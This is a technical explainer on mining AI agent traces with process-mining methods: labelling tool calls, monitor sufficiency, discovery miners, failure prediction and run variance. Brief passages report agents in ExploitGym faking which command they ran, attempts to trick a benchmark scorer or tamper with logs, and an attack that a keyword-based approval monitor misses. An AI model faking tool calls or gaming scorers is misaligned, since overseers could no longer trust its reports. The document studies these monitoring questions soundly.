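The simplest activity mapping uses the tool's name as the label. It always gives the same call the same label, and it works well when each tool does one thing. Adding all the arguments usually makes the labels too specific. "Refund €30 on order 1042" would be a different activity from "refund €25 on order 1043", and in a live shop almost every run would become its own variant. A single argument can still be worth including. If the shop required a manager's approval for large refunds, the log would need separate labels for large and small refunds.

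Tool names fail badly when one tool can do almost anything. Suppose the refund agent carries out every step with a general tool called `run_command`. The five variants in the 100 test runs shrink to three:

| Sequence with one label | Runs | Original sequences |
|---|---|---|
| five commands | 80 | L P C R E, L C P R E |
| four commands | 12 | L P R E |
| six commands | 8 | L L P C R E, L P C R R E |

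In six of the eight runs with six commands, the agent looked up the order twice, which is harmless, but in the other two it paid the customer twice. No later analysis can use the labels to tell these two groups apart.

One remedy is to take the label from the text of the command. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that act by writing code. Such labels would distinguish a program called `refund` from one called `lookup`, but would reveal little about what `python process.py` does. The recorded command may also be false. In the ExploitGym runs, some agents learned to execute one command while appearing to run another. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contain faked tool calls, though all the cases it found were small in scale.

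A language model can instead read the command, its arguments and its result, and assign a label such as "issue refund". This label can capture what the command was for, which the command's name often doesn't. *Semantic Feature Analysis* applies a related method to the text an agent produces over many runs of the same task. Its pipeline groups similar outputs from each step and has a language model name each group.

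The labelling model can also be inconsistent. If it labels a command "issue refund" in one run and "process payment" in another, the log will contain two variants although the agent did the same thing twice. An engineer can limit this by giving the model a fixed list of labels, reusing the label whenever an identical command recurs in the same circumstances, and checking a sample by hand. Coarser categories also help. METR's classifier for the message board was especially unreliable at distinguishing attempts to trick the benchmark's scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so METR combined the two in its chart. The combined category is more reliable, but readers can't tell from it how common each kind of attempt was.

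Any of these mappings may turn out to be wrong, and an engineer who stores only the labels can't correct them later. It is safer to keep the original records and build the log from them.

### Calls that overlap

An event log lists its rows in a single order, but some harnesses run several tool calls at once. Suppose a policy check runs from 10.0 to 10.4 seconds and a refund runs from 10.1 to 10.7. The check comes first in the log whether the engineer sorts by start time or end time, so the refund appears to follow it. But the harness sent the refund before the check returned its answer. If the log records both start and end times, an engineer can apply a stricter test, which counts the check as earlier only if it ended before the refund started.

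Adjacent rows can also be unrelated. If two agents work on different orders in the same run, their calls may alternate, and a directly-follows graph will contain arrows between steps that no single agent took in succession. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) therefore reconstructs links between calls from the data that passes through them. Its prototype links two calls if the later one's arguments contain something the earlier one produced, such as a file name or an identifier. It stores weaker matches separately as candidates, which a language model can help to refine.

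A full evaluation is still under way, using ten traces in which the team marked 234 dependencies by hand. For the refund agent, the refund should depend on the policy check, but the method could miss that dependency. The check might return only "eligible", which the refund call doesn't need to include in its arguments, so no exact match would link the two.

### When a log is sufficient for a rule

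A developer can test these choices against a particular rule before collecting any data. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives a precise criterion. Let *H* be the set of histories that could occur in a deployment. For a history τ, let obs(τ) be the input that reaches the monitor after all filtering and labelling, and let *b*(τ) be the correct answer to the question the rule asks. The observation is sufficient if, for any two histories τ and τ′ in *H*,

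obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⟹ *b*(τ) = *b*(τ′)

For a monitor to always be right, two histories that look the same to it must have the same correct answer. Otherwise, it will give both the same answer and be wrong about one of them. Ferrando also proves the converse, that an exact answer can always be computed from a sufficient observation. For each possible input, the answer is the correct one for any history that produces that input.

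Suppose the refund log omits the order number, and a customer discusses two orders in the same session. These two histories are both possible:

- check policy for 1042, confirm 1042, refund 1042
- check policy for 1042, confirm 1042, refund 1043

The monitor receives both histories as P C R. The agent followed the confirmation rule in one and broke it in the other, so the log is insufficient for checking that rule. It would be sufficient if every session could concern only one order, because the history with the wrong refund would no longer belong to *H*. The log would still be insufficient for checking the one-refund rule across sessions, since two sessions with one refund each might concern the same order or different ones.

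The log can use a code in place of a sensitive order number, as long as each order always gets the same code and no two orders share one. Ferrando similarly notes that a trusted yes-or-no field can replace the credential behind an approval, provided that the approval stays tied to the right incident. If different orders can no longer be told apart, a gate can still refuse every doubtful refund, which prevents wrong payments but may block correct ones.

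Dropping events that seem irrelevant can also change the answer. For example, a rule might require the confirmation to be one of the last two events before the refund. The run P C L L R breaks this rule, but if the engineer filters out lookups, the monitor receives P C R and reports no violation. Ferrando advises checking the criterion again after any change to the filter or the labels.

One bad pair of histories is enough to reject a log, but showing that a log is sufficient requires an argument about every history in *H*. The criterion also takes the order of events as given. Ferrando's model uses the order in which events reach a central point and does not cover reconstructing distributed histories.

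### How much the mapping changes results

Kekatos and colleagues measured how the mapping affects their own rules, which raise an alert when a risky action has no earlier approval. Their program assigns tools to five classes of risky action, such as payments and deletions, by looking for keywords in the tools' names. It treats tools with words like "confirm" in their names as approvals and drops everything else. In one STAC attack, the agent calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`, which the program reduces to two events, an approval and a destructive action. The rule raises no alert because the program counts `confirm_for_deletion` as an approval based only on its name, without checking what the tool returned.

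The researchers labelled 54 tool names by hand, and the keywords gave the same main label for 47. They then repeated the analysis with three alternative mappings. The table shows the results for AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, an old model. Detection is the share of successful attacks that trigger an alert, and the benign firing rate is the share of harmless runs that do.

| Mapping | Detection | Benign firing rate |
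|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Hand labels for the 54 tools, keywords for the rest | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Keywords plus any classes they had missed | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Keywords, without tools that fit several classes | 69.0% | 26.0% |

The benign firing rates come from only 123 harmless runs and correspond to 36, 54, 54 and 32 of them. The hand labels are presumably the most accurate, but they raise the number of false alarms by half because they put more tools into the risky classes, and ordinary tasks use those tools too. Improving the labels can therefore expose a weakness in a rule that labelling errors had partly hidden.

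An earlier version of the keyword list included "ack", intended to match tools that acknowledge something, but those letters also occur in "Slack". Every call that invited a user to Slack or removed one therefore counted as an approval and suppressed all later alerts in that run. Correcting this raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. The refund agent could have the same problem. If its policy tool were called `get_refund_policy`, a search for "refund" would match it and turn L P C R E into L R C R E, so the log would show two refunds in a run that paid only one.

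Cho and colleagues, by contrast, found little difference in fitness between a coarse mapping and a finer one. They built an automaton from recorded runs and measured its fitness, which they define as the share of a run's activities that the automaton can replay, averaged over all runs. They tried four levels of detail, from labels that distinguish only who produced a message to labels that name the tool, and fitness stayed at 0.999 or above at every level. Three of the four levels gave identical results on the two datasets they tabulate, so the test really compares only two mappings. On runs of a coding agent called SWE-agent, the coarse mapping had two labels and the finer one had 18.

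A harmful mapping can still produce high fitness, because removing distinctions makes runs easier to replay. If `run_command` is the only label, an automaton that accepts any number of commands replays all 100 refund runs with a fitness of 1, including the fourteen that break a rule.

Cho and colleagues' second, more informative measure is how well the automaton predicts which runs will fail. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On SWE-agent the coarse labels did about as well as the finer ones (0.663 against 0.659), but on four of the twelve datasets they lowered the score by 0.05 to 0.20. In all four, the coarse mapping left at most three different labels and no longer identified the tool.

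## Finding the usual paths across many runs

An engineer can read the five variants of the refund log in a minute, but many agents repeat the same path far less often. Cho and colleagues found 1,730 different paths in 2,000 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent. Process discovery, the part of process mining that builds a model from an event log, condenses such a set of runs into one diagram. The diagram usually hides some differences between runs and allows some paths that no run took.

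### The directly-follows graph

The simplest such diagram is the directly-follows graph. For the refund log it has nine arrows, shown here with the number of times each occurred:

| | to L (look up) | to P (policy) | to C (confirm) | to R (refund) | to E (email) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from L | 6 | 80 | 20 | – | – |
| from P | – | – | 68 | 32 | – |
| from C | – | 20 | – | 68 | – |
| from R | – | – | – | 2 | 100 |

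The counts add up to 396 because each of the 496 events has a successor, except the last in each run. Some faults are easy to see, such as the two double refunds, which appear as an arrow from R to itself. The six repeated lookups also appear as an arrow from L to itself, but they are harmless.

The twelve runs without a confirmation are harder to spot. Their path, L P R E, uses the arrows from L to P, from P to R and from R to E, and runs that break no rule also use all three. If the engineer deletes the twelve runs, the counts on these arrows fall to 68, 20 and 88, but the graph keeps the same nine arrows. Someone who compares only the arrows in this month's graph with last month's would therefore not notice that the agent has started to skip confirmations. Counting events would help more, since the log has 102 refunds but only 88 confirmations.

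The graph also allows paths that never happened. All 100 runs checked the policy, but you can follow the arrows along L C R E, which is a refund without a policy check. This path joins the start of L C P R E to the end of L P C R E, which is possible because each arrow depends only on the latest activity.

We can't tell from the log alone whether L C R E is impossible or just hasn't happened yet. Cho and colleagues cite a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold, which implies that examples of what a system did are not enough, in general, to identify the automaton that produced them. Every discovery method therefore relies on an assumption about how far to generalise from the recorded runs.

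### Heuristic and inductive miners

A heuristic miner starts from the same counts but keeps an arrow only if one activity follows the other much more often than the reverse. If |a > b| is the number of times that b came immediately after a, the usual score for the arrow from a to b is

(|a > b| − |b > a|) / (|a > b| + |b > a| + 1)

The arrow from L to P scores 80/81, or 0.99. The arrow from P to C scores only 48/89, or 0.54, because those steps also occur in the opposite order. An arrow from an activity to itself that occurs *n* times scores *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.67 for the double refunds and 0.86 for the double lookups. With a threshold of 0.9, the miner drops these weaker arrows. Because P and C often occur next to each other in both orders, it treats them as two steps that must both happen, in either order. The result is a flowchart with L first, then P and C in either order, then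 R, then E.

This flowchart excludes both the missing confirmations and the double refunds, but only because they are rare. If ten runs had issued the refund twice, the arrow from R to R would score 10/11, or 0.91, and the flowchart would include double refunds as part of the normal process.

An inductive miner works from the top down. It looks for a way to divide the activities into groups that follow one another, exclude one another, run in parallel or repeat, then divides each group the same way. In the refund log it finds one or more lookups, then a policy check and an optional confirmation in either order, then one or more refunds, and finally an email. This model reproduces every run. It also rules out L C R E, which has no policy check, because every run in the log contains one.

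Fitness and precision are two measures that help to compare such models. Fitness is how much of the recorded behaviour a model can reproduce. The simplest formula is the share of runs it reproduces from start to finish, while other formulas give partial credit to a run that deviates in one place. Precision is how little the model allows beyond the recorded behaviour. One way to calculate it is to go through the 496 events and count, at each point, the activities the model allows next and those that came next in some run with the same beginning. Precision is the second total divided by the first. After L C, for example, the directly-follows graph allows P or R, but all 20 runs that began this way continued with P.

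| Model of the refund log | Fitness | Precision | Allows L P R E | Allows L C R E | Allows repeated refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly-follows graph | 1.00 | 0.83 | yes | yes | yes |
| Heuristic miner, threshold 0.9 | 0.80 | 1.00 | no | no | no |
| Inductive miner | 1.00 | 0.93 | yes | no | yes |
| Flower model | 1.00 | 0.34 | yes | yes | yes |

(The heuristic model's precision covers only the 80 runs that it reproduces.)

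The flower model allows any activity at any time, any number of times. It is named after its diagram, in which the activities are arranged like petals around a centre. Like the automaton with `run_command` as its only label, it has perfect fitness but gives no information about the order of events, so a fitness close to 1 means little without the precision. Even a model with high precision can allow violations of the shop's rules, because precision only compares the model with the log. The inductive model has a precision of 0.93 and still allows missing confirmations and double refunds, since both are in the log.

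On real agent traces, standard miners produce models that are closer to the flower model. Cho and colleagues ran the miners in PM4Py, an open-source library, on ten datasets of agent runs. The heuristic miner's models had a fitness of 0.95 to 1.00 but a precision of only 0.20 to 0.80. The inductive miner's models had a fitness of about 1.00 and a precision of 0.10 to 0.46. On SWE-agent, precision was 0.20 for the heuristic miner and 0.13 for the inductive miner. The highest precision, 0.80, was on a set of telecom support tasks. The models discovered there have far fewer steps than the dataset's 42 activities, so the miners probably worked from coarser labels, which would make that figure hard to compare with the others.

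### A small automaton from thousands of runs

Cho and colleagues propose a method of their own for agent traces, which they describe as a classical construction with a new application. It has three steps:

1. Put all the runs into a tree in which runs share a branch for as long as their activities are the same. Each distinct beginning of a run is a state, so the refund log produces 19 states.
2. Merge all states that have the same latest activity. The refund log now has six states, one for each activity and one for the start.
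3. Remove any arrow that occurs only once in the whole log, unless it is the only way out of its state.

Up to the third step, the result is the directly-follows graph read as an automaton. The third step changes nothing in the refund log, because the rarest arrow there occurs twice. But if only one run had paid twice, this step would remove the arrow from R to R. The diagram would then not show the double payment, although replaying that run through the automaton would still expose it.

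The team applied the method to twelve public datasets, which cover coding, web browsing, desktop and phone use, customer service and other tasks. The automata had between 7 and 43 states and a fitness of at least 0.997 on runs not used to build them. Reported build times were at most 110 milliseconds. Each automaton always has one more state than its dataset has activities, so its small size isn't evidence that agents behave simply.

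To measure precision, the team fed the automata random sequences and shuffled versions of real runs. On the seven datasets they tabulate, the automata rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of the shuffled ones. The team compared these results with the miners' precision of 0.00 to 0.80, but the two measures are different. One forbidden pair of neighbours is enough to reject a sequence, and a shuffled run of 80 steps will almost certainly contain one. Even the refund graph, which allows a refund without a policy check, rejects 118 of the 120 orderings of L, P, C, R and E.

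A harder test is to delete a single step from a real run, which resembles an agent skipping a step. The automata rejected between 61% and 98% of these altered runs. They did worst on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, where they accepted 20% to 39% of the runs with a missing step. This weakness matters for the refund agent, because deleting either P or C from L P C R E leaves a path that the refund graph allows.

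The arrows can also help predict what an agent will do next. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini, an old model, the start of a run and asked for the next activity. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, it was right 27.6% of the time with no other information and 65.1% of the time when it was also given the most common next steps and continuations. Adding a description of the whole graph gave only 52.2%. The team chose the prompt format on these same retail tasks, which may have inflated the 65.1%, but the same format also beat an existing method, Agent Workflow Memory, on seven other datasets.

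### Predicting which runs will fail

Replaying a run also produces data for predicting failure. Cho and colleagues recorded how often each run visited each state, how long the messages in that state were, how many errors occurred, and how surprising each step was. The surprise of a step is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of times that step followed the current state in earlier runs. In the refund log, a second refund straight after the first has a surprise of 5.7 bits, because this happened after only two of the 102 refunds. Going from the policy check to the refund has a surprise of 1.6 bits, whether or not the customer confirmed first.

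A classifier trained on this data gave each run a risk score. Its AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 on eight datasets of real runs, and was highest on τ²-bench's telecom tasks. Fitness alone had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, because failed and successful runs both replay almost perfectly.

A score with a high AUROC can still rank the worst failures as low risk. If an engineer scores the refund runs by length and treats shorter runs as riskier, the score has an AUROC of 0.86 for finding the fourteen runs that break a rule, because the twelve without a confirmation are the shortest. But it ranks the two double refunds among the least risky runs, because they are the longest.

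It is also unclear how much of the predictive power comes from the automaton. On SWE-agent, a simple classifier scored 0.813 with the data for each state and 0.793 with ordinary statistics about the sequence of activities. Those statistics left out message lengths and errors, so the small difference may come from these and not from the automaton.

The team also simulated a monitor that would stop failing runs early. It used two thresholds, one on how much a run revisits earlier states and one on how many different states it has reached. On SWE-agent, it stopped runs after 32% of their steps on average and caught 95.5% of the failures. Of the runs it stopped, 85.9% were going to fail, slightly more than the 84.3% of all runs that failed. The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, was 0.904, while stopping every run would have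 scored 0.914. The reported rates imply that the monitor would also have stopped about 84% of the runs that were going to succeed.

Raising the threshold for revisited states to 0.957 removed the false alarms on SWE-agent, but the monitor then caught only 11.3% of the failures. With the original two thresholds, the monitor separated failures from successes somewhat better on τ²-bench's airline tasks. On the retail tasks, the runs it stopped were slightly less likely to fail than the average run.

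### One automaton for four models

τ²-bench includes runs by four language models, all of them now old: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each of its three sets of tasks (airline, retail and telecom), Cho and colleagues built one automaton that replays every model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. They conclude that, on these tasks, the harness shapes the structure of an agent's behaviour more than the model does.

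The result of 1.000 is weak evidence for this, because the team built each automaton from the runs of all four models. Merging states never removes a path, so each automaton will replay nearly everything any of the models did, even if they behaved very differently.

A better test is to build the automaton from one model's runs and replay another model's runs on it. Average fitness was 0.962 for the airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom, compared with 1.000 when the runs came from the same model. So the models share most of their transitions, but they don't all follow the same sequences of tool calls, as an appendix to the paper claims. Some of the similarity also comes from the conversation format. In the airline tasks, for example, a text message from the agent can only be followed by a message from the user.

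Even the better test can't show that the harness matters more than the model, because the team never varied the harness. To test that, they would need to run each model in several harnesses on the same tasks and compare the variation between harnesses with the variation between models.

High fitness can also hide differences that matter. If one model always asked for confirmation before a refund and another skipped it in 12% of runs, the refund graph would replay both with a fitness of 1.000, because skipping the confirmation uses no new arrow. Cho and colleagues' failure predictions suggest that the models they tested fail in partly different ways, even though one automaton can replay them all. A predictor trained and tested on the same model had an average AUROC of 0.877, but this fell to 0.786 when the test runs came from a different model. For the airline tasks, it fell from 0.926 to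 0.773.

### Deciding whether a branch was intended

Fournier and colleagues use the term "decision point" for a branch that the developer intended and "variation point" for one that the instructions left open. Their calculator experiment shows how a developer might tell the two apart.

They drew two diagrams from the log. A heuristic miner produced the first, which shows the order and frequency of the tool calls. A causal method produced the second. It used the times of the calls to estimate which ones depended on which, and marked the places where runs split. Runs split, for example, after the calculating agent had done the division. In some runs the same agent then did the addition, and in others the manager did it, against its instructions.

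The researchers described this split in a sentence and used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to search the application's code for a matching instruction. The model identified the line that sets the order of operations (multiplication, division, addition, subtraction) as implying the split. This was only half right, because the line explains why addition comes after division but doesn't specify which agent should do it. The order of operations was therefore intended, but the alternation between the agents was not.

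Giving the manager an empty list of tools didn't fully solve the problem, because it still called some. The researchers then changed the task description to say that only the calculating agent should use tools, and told the manager that it "NEVER performs calculations". After that, only the calculating agent called tools. The original configuration had listed the maths tools for the whole group of agents, which may be how the manager got access to them.

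The same method would help with the refund agent. Twenty runs obtained the confirmation before the policy check, and the shop's rules explicitly allow either order. Twelve other runs skipped the confirmation, which nothing in the rules allows.

### Using the paths to change the agent

In *COMPASS*, Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth use discovered paths to rewrite an agent's prompt. The agent answers questions about companies in the semiconductor industry by writing database queries. It has one tool to search for a company or other entity, one to describe it, and one to run a query. They asked the agent each of 69 questions ten times and sorted the 690 runs by whether it judged itself successful.

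In the unsuccessful runs, the agent was more likely to go straight from a search to a query without first requesting a description (14% against 9%). The researchers therefore added a list of allowed and restricted actions to the prompt and told the agent about its limit of ten action cycles. These premature queries fell from 10% to 5%. In a second revision, they encouraged the agent to alternate between exploring the data and writing queries, because runs with that pattern had given better answers.

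They scored the answers by F1, which here combines the share of returned results that were correct with the share of correct results that the agent returned. Harder questions require more links between pieces of data:

| Links needed | Original prompt | With restricted actions | With alternating phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Two | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Three | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
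| Four | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Answers improved for questions with up to three links and got worse for those with four. Dorsch and colleagues suggest that the fixed steps made the agent more reliable but also more rigid. They also report less variation between runs after the first revision, but the evidence is weak. The average standard deviation fell only from 3.3% to 3.0%, and variation fell on just 24 of the 69 questions. The researchers used the same questions to find the patterns and to test the new prompts, so the gains might be smaller on new questions.

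A diagram can show that unsuccessful runs often skip a step, but not that skipping it causes failure, because difficult questions might lead to both. The experiment changes the prompt and runs the questions again, which directly tests whether the advice helps.

### Turning paths into programs

Another option is to take repeated work away from the model. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) converts groups of similar runs into programs that call a model only for decisions that can't be determined from the runs. Because an agent may make two independent calls one after the other by chance, the compiler requires one call to precede another only if the later call uses a value that must have come from the earlier one. If the value might have come from somewhere else, such as the user's request, the compiler records a suspected link but doesn't enforce the order.

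They tested a simplified version of this rule on T1, a collection of artificially generated travel conversations with 15,775 known dependencies between calls. The simplified rule had an F1 of 0.936, compared with 0.711 for treating every pair of neighbouring calls as a dependency. Only 58% of those neighbouring pairs were real dependencies. Keeping just the pairs that recurred in many runs, much as a heuristic miner would, raised the F1 only from 0.711 to 0.712.

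El Yadouni and Li acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because their rule also received markers that showed where the same value appeared again. On average, 8.2 possible sources remained for each value, so the rule didn't work mainly by excluding other sources. It picked the most recent one. When the researchers picked one at random instead, the F1 dropped to 0.420, which shows that order still contributed a great deal to the result.

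They also compiled a task from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, in which an agent requests money through the payment service Venmo. Three recorded runs had used 34 calls, about half of them to read documentation, and the compiled program used 11. They tested the method by building the program from two runs and executing it on the third, holding out each run in turn. It passed 15 of 21 checks. All six failures came from one case, in which the recipient was missing from the Venmo friend list and neither of the other runs had looked in the phone's contacts. It is encouraging that the program then stopped without requesting any money, but the test covered only three instances of one task, and the researchers had to write code by hand to interpret the requests.

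The compiler refused to produce a program for a second task, which involved a music playlist, because the recordings didn't establish whether the agent should add songs or remove them.

Relying on data flow alone would be risky for the refund agent. The refund call needs the order number from the lookup, but it might not use any value from the policy check or the confirmation, so the program could issue the refund before either of them. The compiler can label steps that a policy requires, but only if it has access to the policy. The directly-follows graph records the usual order of steps but doesn't show which parts of that order are necessary.

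*Semantic Feature Analysis* uses its mined graph to organise what the agent wrote at each step. The named groups of outputs could show differences that a graph of tool calls misses. For example, two refund runs might both follow L P C R E, even though the agent asks one customer a clear question and the other a misleading one.

### Having a language model read the traces

Instead of using process discovery, an engineer could ask a language model to read all the runs and describe what usually happens. This might work well for 100 short refund runs. The model could read the messages as well as the activity labels, so it might detect that a customer said "yes" to a different order. It could also look for problems that nobody had thought to label.

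This approach is weak at counting. El Yadouni and Li's full compiler is a language model that follows written instructions, and their tables for the Venmo task list only 30 of the 34 calls. The tables also support two different counts of the calls that read documentation, 11 and 13. A program that builds a directly-follows graph produces the same counts every time, and another engineer can check them.

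A language model's reading can still be more accurate where the task requires judgement. The full compiler identified dependencies in T1 with a precision and recall of 0.992, compared with 0.928 and 0.943 for the simplified rule. However, the full compiler's figures come from a single run on 250 dependencies, while the simplified rule's come from all 15,775. El Yadouni and Li didn't record which version of the model they used or publish its individual answers, so nobody can repeat or check that part of the test.

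The two approaches work better together. In the refund log, a short program can find the twelve runs that have a refund but no confirmation, and a language model can then read those twelve and suggest why the agent didn't ask for confirmation. For example, the agent may have taken "please refund me" in the customer's first message as confirmation. An engineer can check that explanation by reading twelve traces instead of a hundred.

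## Measuring how much behaviour varies between runs

Twelve of the 100 refund runs skipped the confirmation, but another 100 runs of the same agent might have included eight or seventeen skips. To predict how often the agent will skip it, an engineer needs a rate with a margin of error. Knowing why the runs differ also helps, because some causes are much easier to control than others.

### What a replay can hold fixed

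In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) sort the causes of variation by where they enter the system and ask what a replay would have to control in each case. A replay repeats a run under conditions as close to the original as possible. The table applies a version of their scheme to the refund agent.

| Source of variation | Refund example | What a replay needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of tokens | The model draws a refund call where it could have drawn a question | The same model, input, settings and random seed |
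| Numerical effects | Rounding changes which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first | Control of the server's hardware, software and workload |
| Context | The agent retrieves an outdated version of the policy | A stored copy of the model's exact input |
| Tools and environment | The payment service times out | Recorded results or a snapshot of the environment |
| Updates | The provider replaces the model, or the developer edits the prompt | The old versions |

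The seed is the number that starts the software's sequence of random draws. A developer who runs the model on their own computers can usually fix the seed easily. Hydari and Iqbal point out that in a hosted service, fixing the seed usually can't remove the numerical effects, because the customer doesn't control the servers.

Recorded tool results work only as long as the agent keeps making the same calls. If a replayed agent looks up a different order, the recording has no result for that call, and the engineer needs a copy of the database that can respond to any call.

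Exact replay is useful for studying one failure, but it can't show how often that failure occurs. If the agent skipped a confirmation in the original run, an exact replay will skip it every time. To estimate the rate, an engineer has to rerun the task and allow everything that varies in live use to vary.

### Variation at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes random draws but not rounding errors. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and the order in which a processor adds numbers can depend on how many requests it handles together. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model chose "know" over "have" in one configuration, with probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91%, but chose "have" over "know" in another, with probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%.

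Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (quoted in Willison, 2025) says that hosted models vary at temperature zero mainly because the number of requests in a batch changes with other customers' traffic. The lab requested 1,000 completions of one prompt from a Qwen model at temperature zero and received 80 different ones, according to a summary called *The Unseen Variable*. All 1,000 were identical once the lab used software whose calculations don't depend on the batch size.

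Making inference deterministic slows it down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang's deterministic mode, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's implementation. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, so a developer can repeat a run exactly even at a temperature above zero.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models in twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test, AIME'24, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across these combinations. With a 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so a few changed answers can change the score a lot. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the same model's standard deviation was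 about one point.

Those experiments measured single answers, whereas Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured whole agent runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They combined three open models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on 500 programming tasks, 60,000 runs in all. The score for one pass through all the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. At temperature zero, one agent's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

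The runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change how well an agent performs. In one of the harnesses, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 20.4% of the tasks at zero and 31.4% at its recommended temperature. Results from testing an agent at zero therefore may not hold when it is deployed at another temperature.

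### From a count to a rate

Neither process mining nor runtime verification alone gives the rate of future violations. Li, Polyvyanyy and Leemans (*Stochastic Alignments*, 2025) explain that stochastic process mining treats an event log as a finite sample from a probability distribution over traces. That sample can be used to estimate the rate of future violations if the distribution stays the same. Suppose an update after the 50th of 100 refund runs raised the share of skipped confirmations from 4% to 20%. The log would still contain twelve runs with skipped confirmations, but 12% would be the wrong rate for both versions.

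A monitor can identify all twelve runs correctly, but each verdict applies only to one finished or ongoing run and gives no probability for the next. To estimate a future rate from either method, an engineer has to assume that future runs will resemble the recorded ones.

If that assumption holds and the runs are independent, a Wilson interval gives the margin of error. For an observed share *p* in *n* runs, its ends are

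(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 12 skipped confirmations in 100 runs, the interval is about 7% to 20%. With two double refunds, it is 0.6% to 7%, so the higher end is more than ten times the lower.

A path may also be missing from the log because it is rare. If the agent takes a path in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 63% for 100 runs, and it takes 299 runs to reach 95%.

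The number of runs needed can be much larger if the path depends on a step that only some runs reach. Fournier and colleagues worked out this number for one branching point in their calculator. Only 122 of their 290 runs had reached it, and they needed another 176 that did. At the same ratio, that meant running the whole application 418 more times.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, so a developer can't pick a threshold that the agent happens to have met. Suppose at least 95% of runs must follow the confirmation rule. A test of 59 runs with no violations would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the agent meets this minimum, as would a test of 93 runs with at most one violation. The developer must also choose between these tests in advance, because trying the second after failing the first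 gives the agent an extra chance to pass.

### Succeeding every time

An agent that keeps the confirmation rule in 88% of runs is much less likely to keep it in every run of a series. If runs are independent, the probability of keeping it eight times in a row is 0.88⁸, or about 0.36. Given the uncertainty in the 12% violation rate, that probability could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.56.

Benchmarks score repeated attempts at a task using pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k*, the probability that all of them do. A programmer who can test several proposed fixes and keep the best may care more about pass@*k*. For a refund agent, pass^*k* is more relevant, because a correct second run doesn't undo an unauthorised payment in the first.

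In one of the combinations Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. It solved 52.9% of them at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). If every attempt at every task had the same independent 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because tasks differ in difficulty, so the agent solves some almost every time and others almost never.

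### Runs that share a task or an environment

Agents with the same average can therefore behave very differently. One agent might skip the confirmation in a random 12% of runs, whatever the request. Another might always skip it for 12% of requests, perhaps those that begin "please refund me", and never for the rest. If an engineer picks a request at random and runs it eight times, the first agent follows the rule in all eight runs with probability 0.36 and the second with probability 0.88.

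Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, distinguish such cases with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between repeated runs of the same task. The first imaginary agent has an ICC of 0 and the second an ICC of 1.

When the ICC is high, repeated runs of one task add little information about other tasks. Running each of *n* tasks *m* times gives roughly as much information as *nm*/(1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC) independent runs. If the ICC were 0.5, ten runs of each of ten refund requests would be equivalent to only about 18 independent runs. With a 12% rate of skipped confirmations, the interval would then widen from 7–20% to about 4–34%.

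The 100 runs in the refund example all repeat one request. If the runs are independent of each other, the 7–20% interval is valid for that request, but it doesn't cover requests from other customers.

A shared environment causes a similar problem. If the payment service was slow for ten minutes and both double refunds occurred then, the engineer has observed one outage, not two independent faults. Recording the time and the service's condition lets the engineer check for this.

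Mustahsan and colleagues recommend spreading a fixed number of runs over as many tasks as possible. They calculate that 100 tasks with four runs each have a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. This assumes that the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, a higher ratio than in any of their reported results, but the reduction is still 65% if the two variances are equal. Measuring consistency, however, requires repeated runs of each task. Their estimates of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on structured tasks, and after at least 32 on complex ones.

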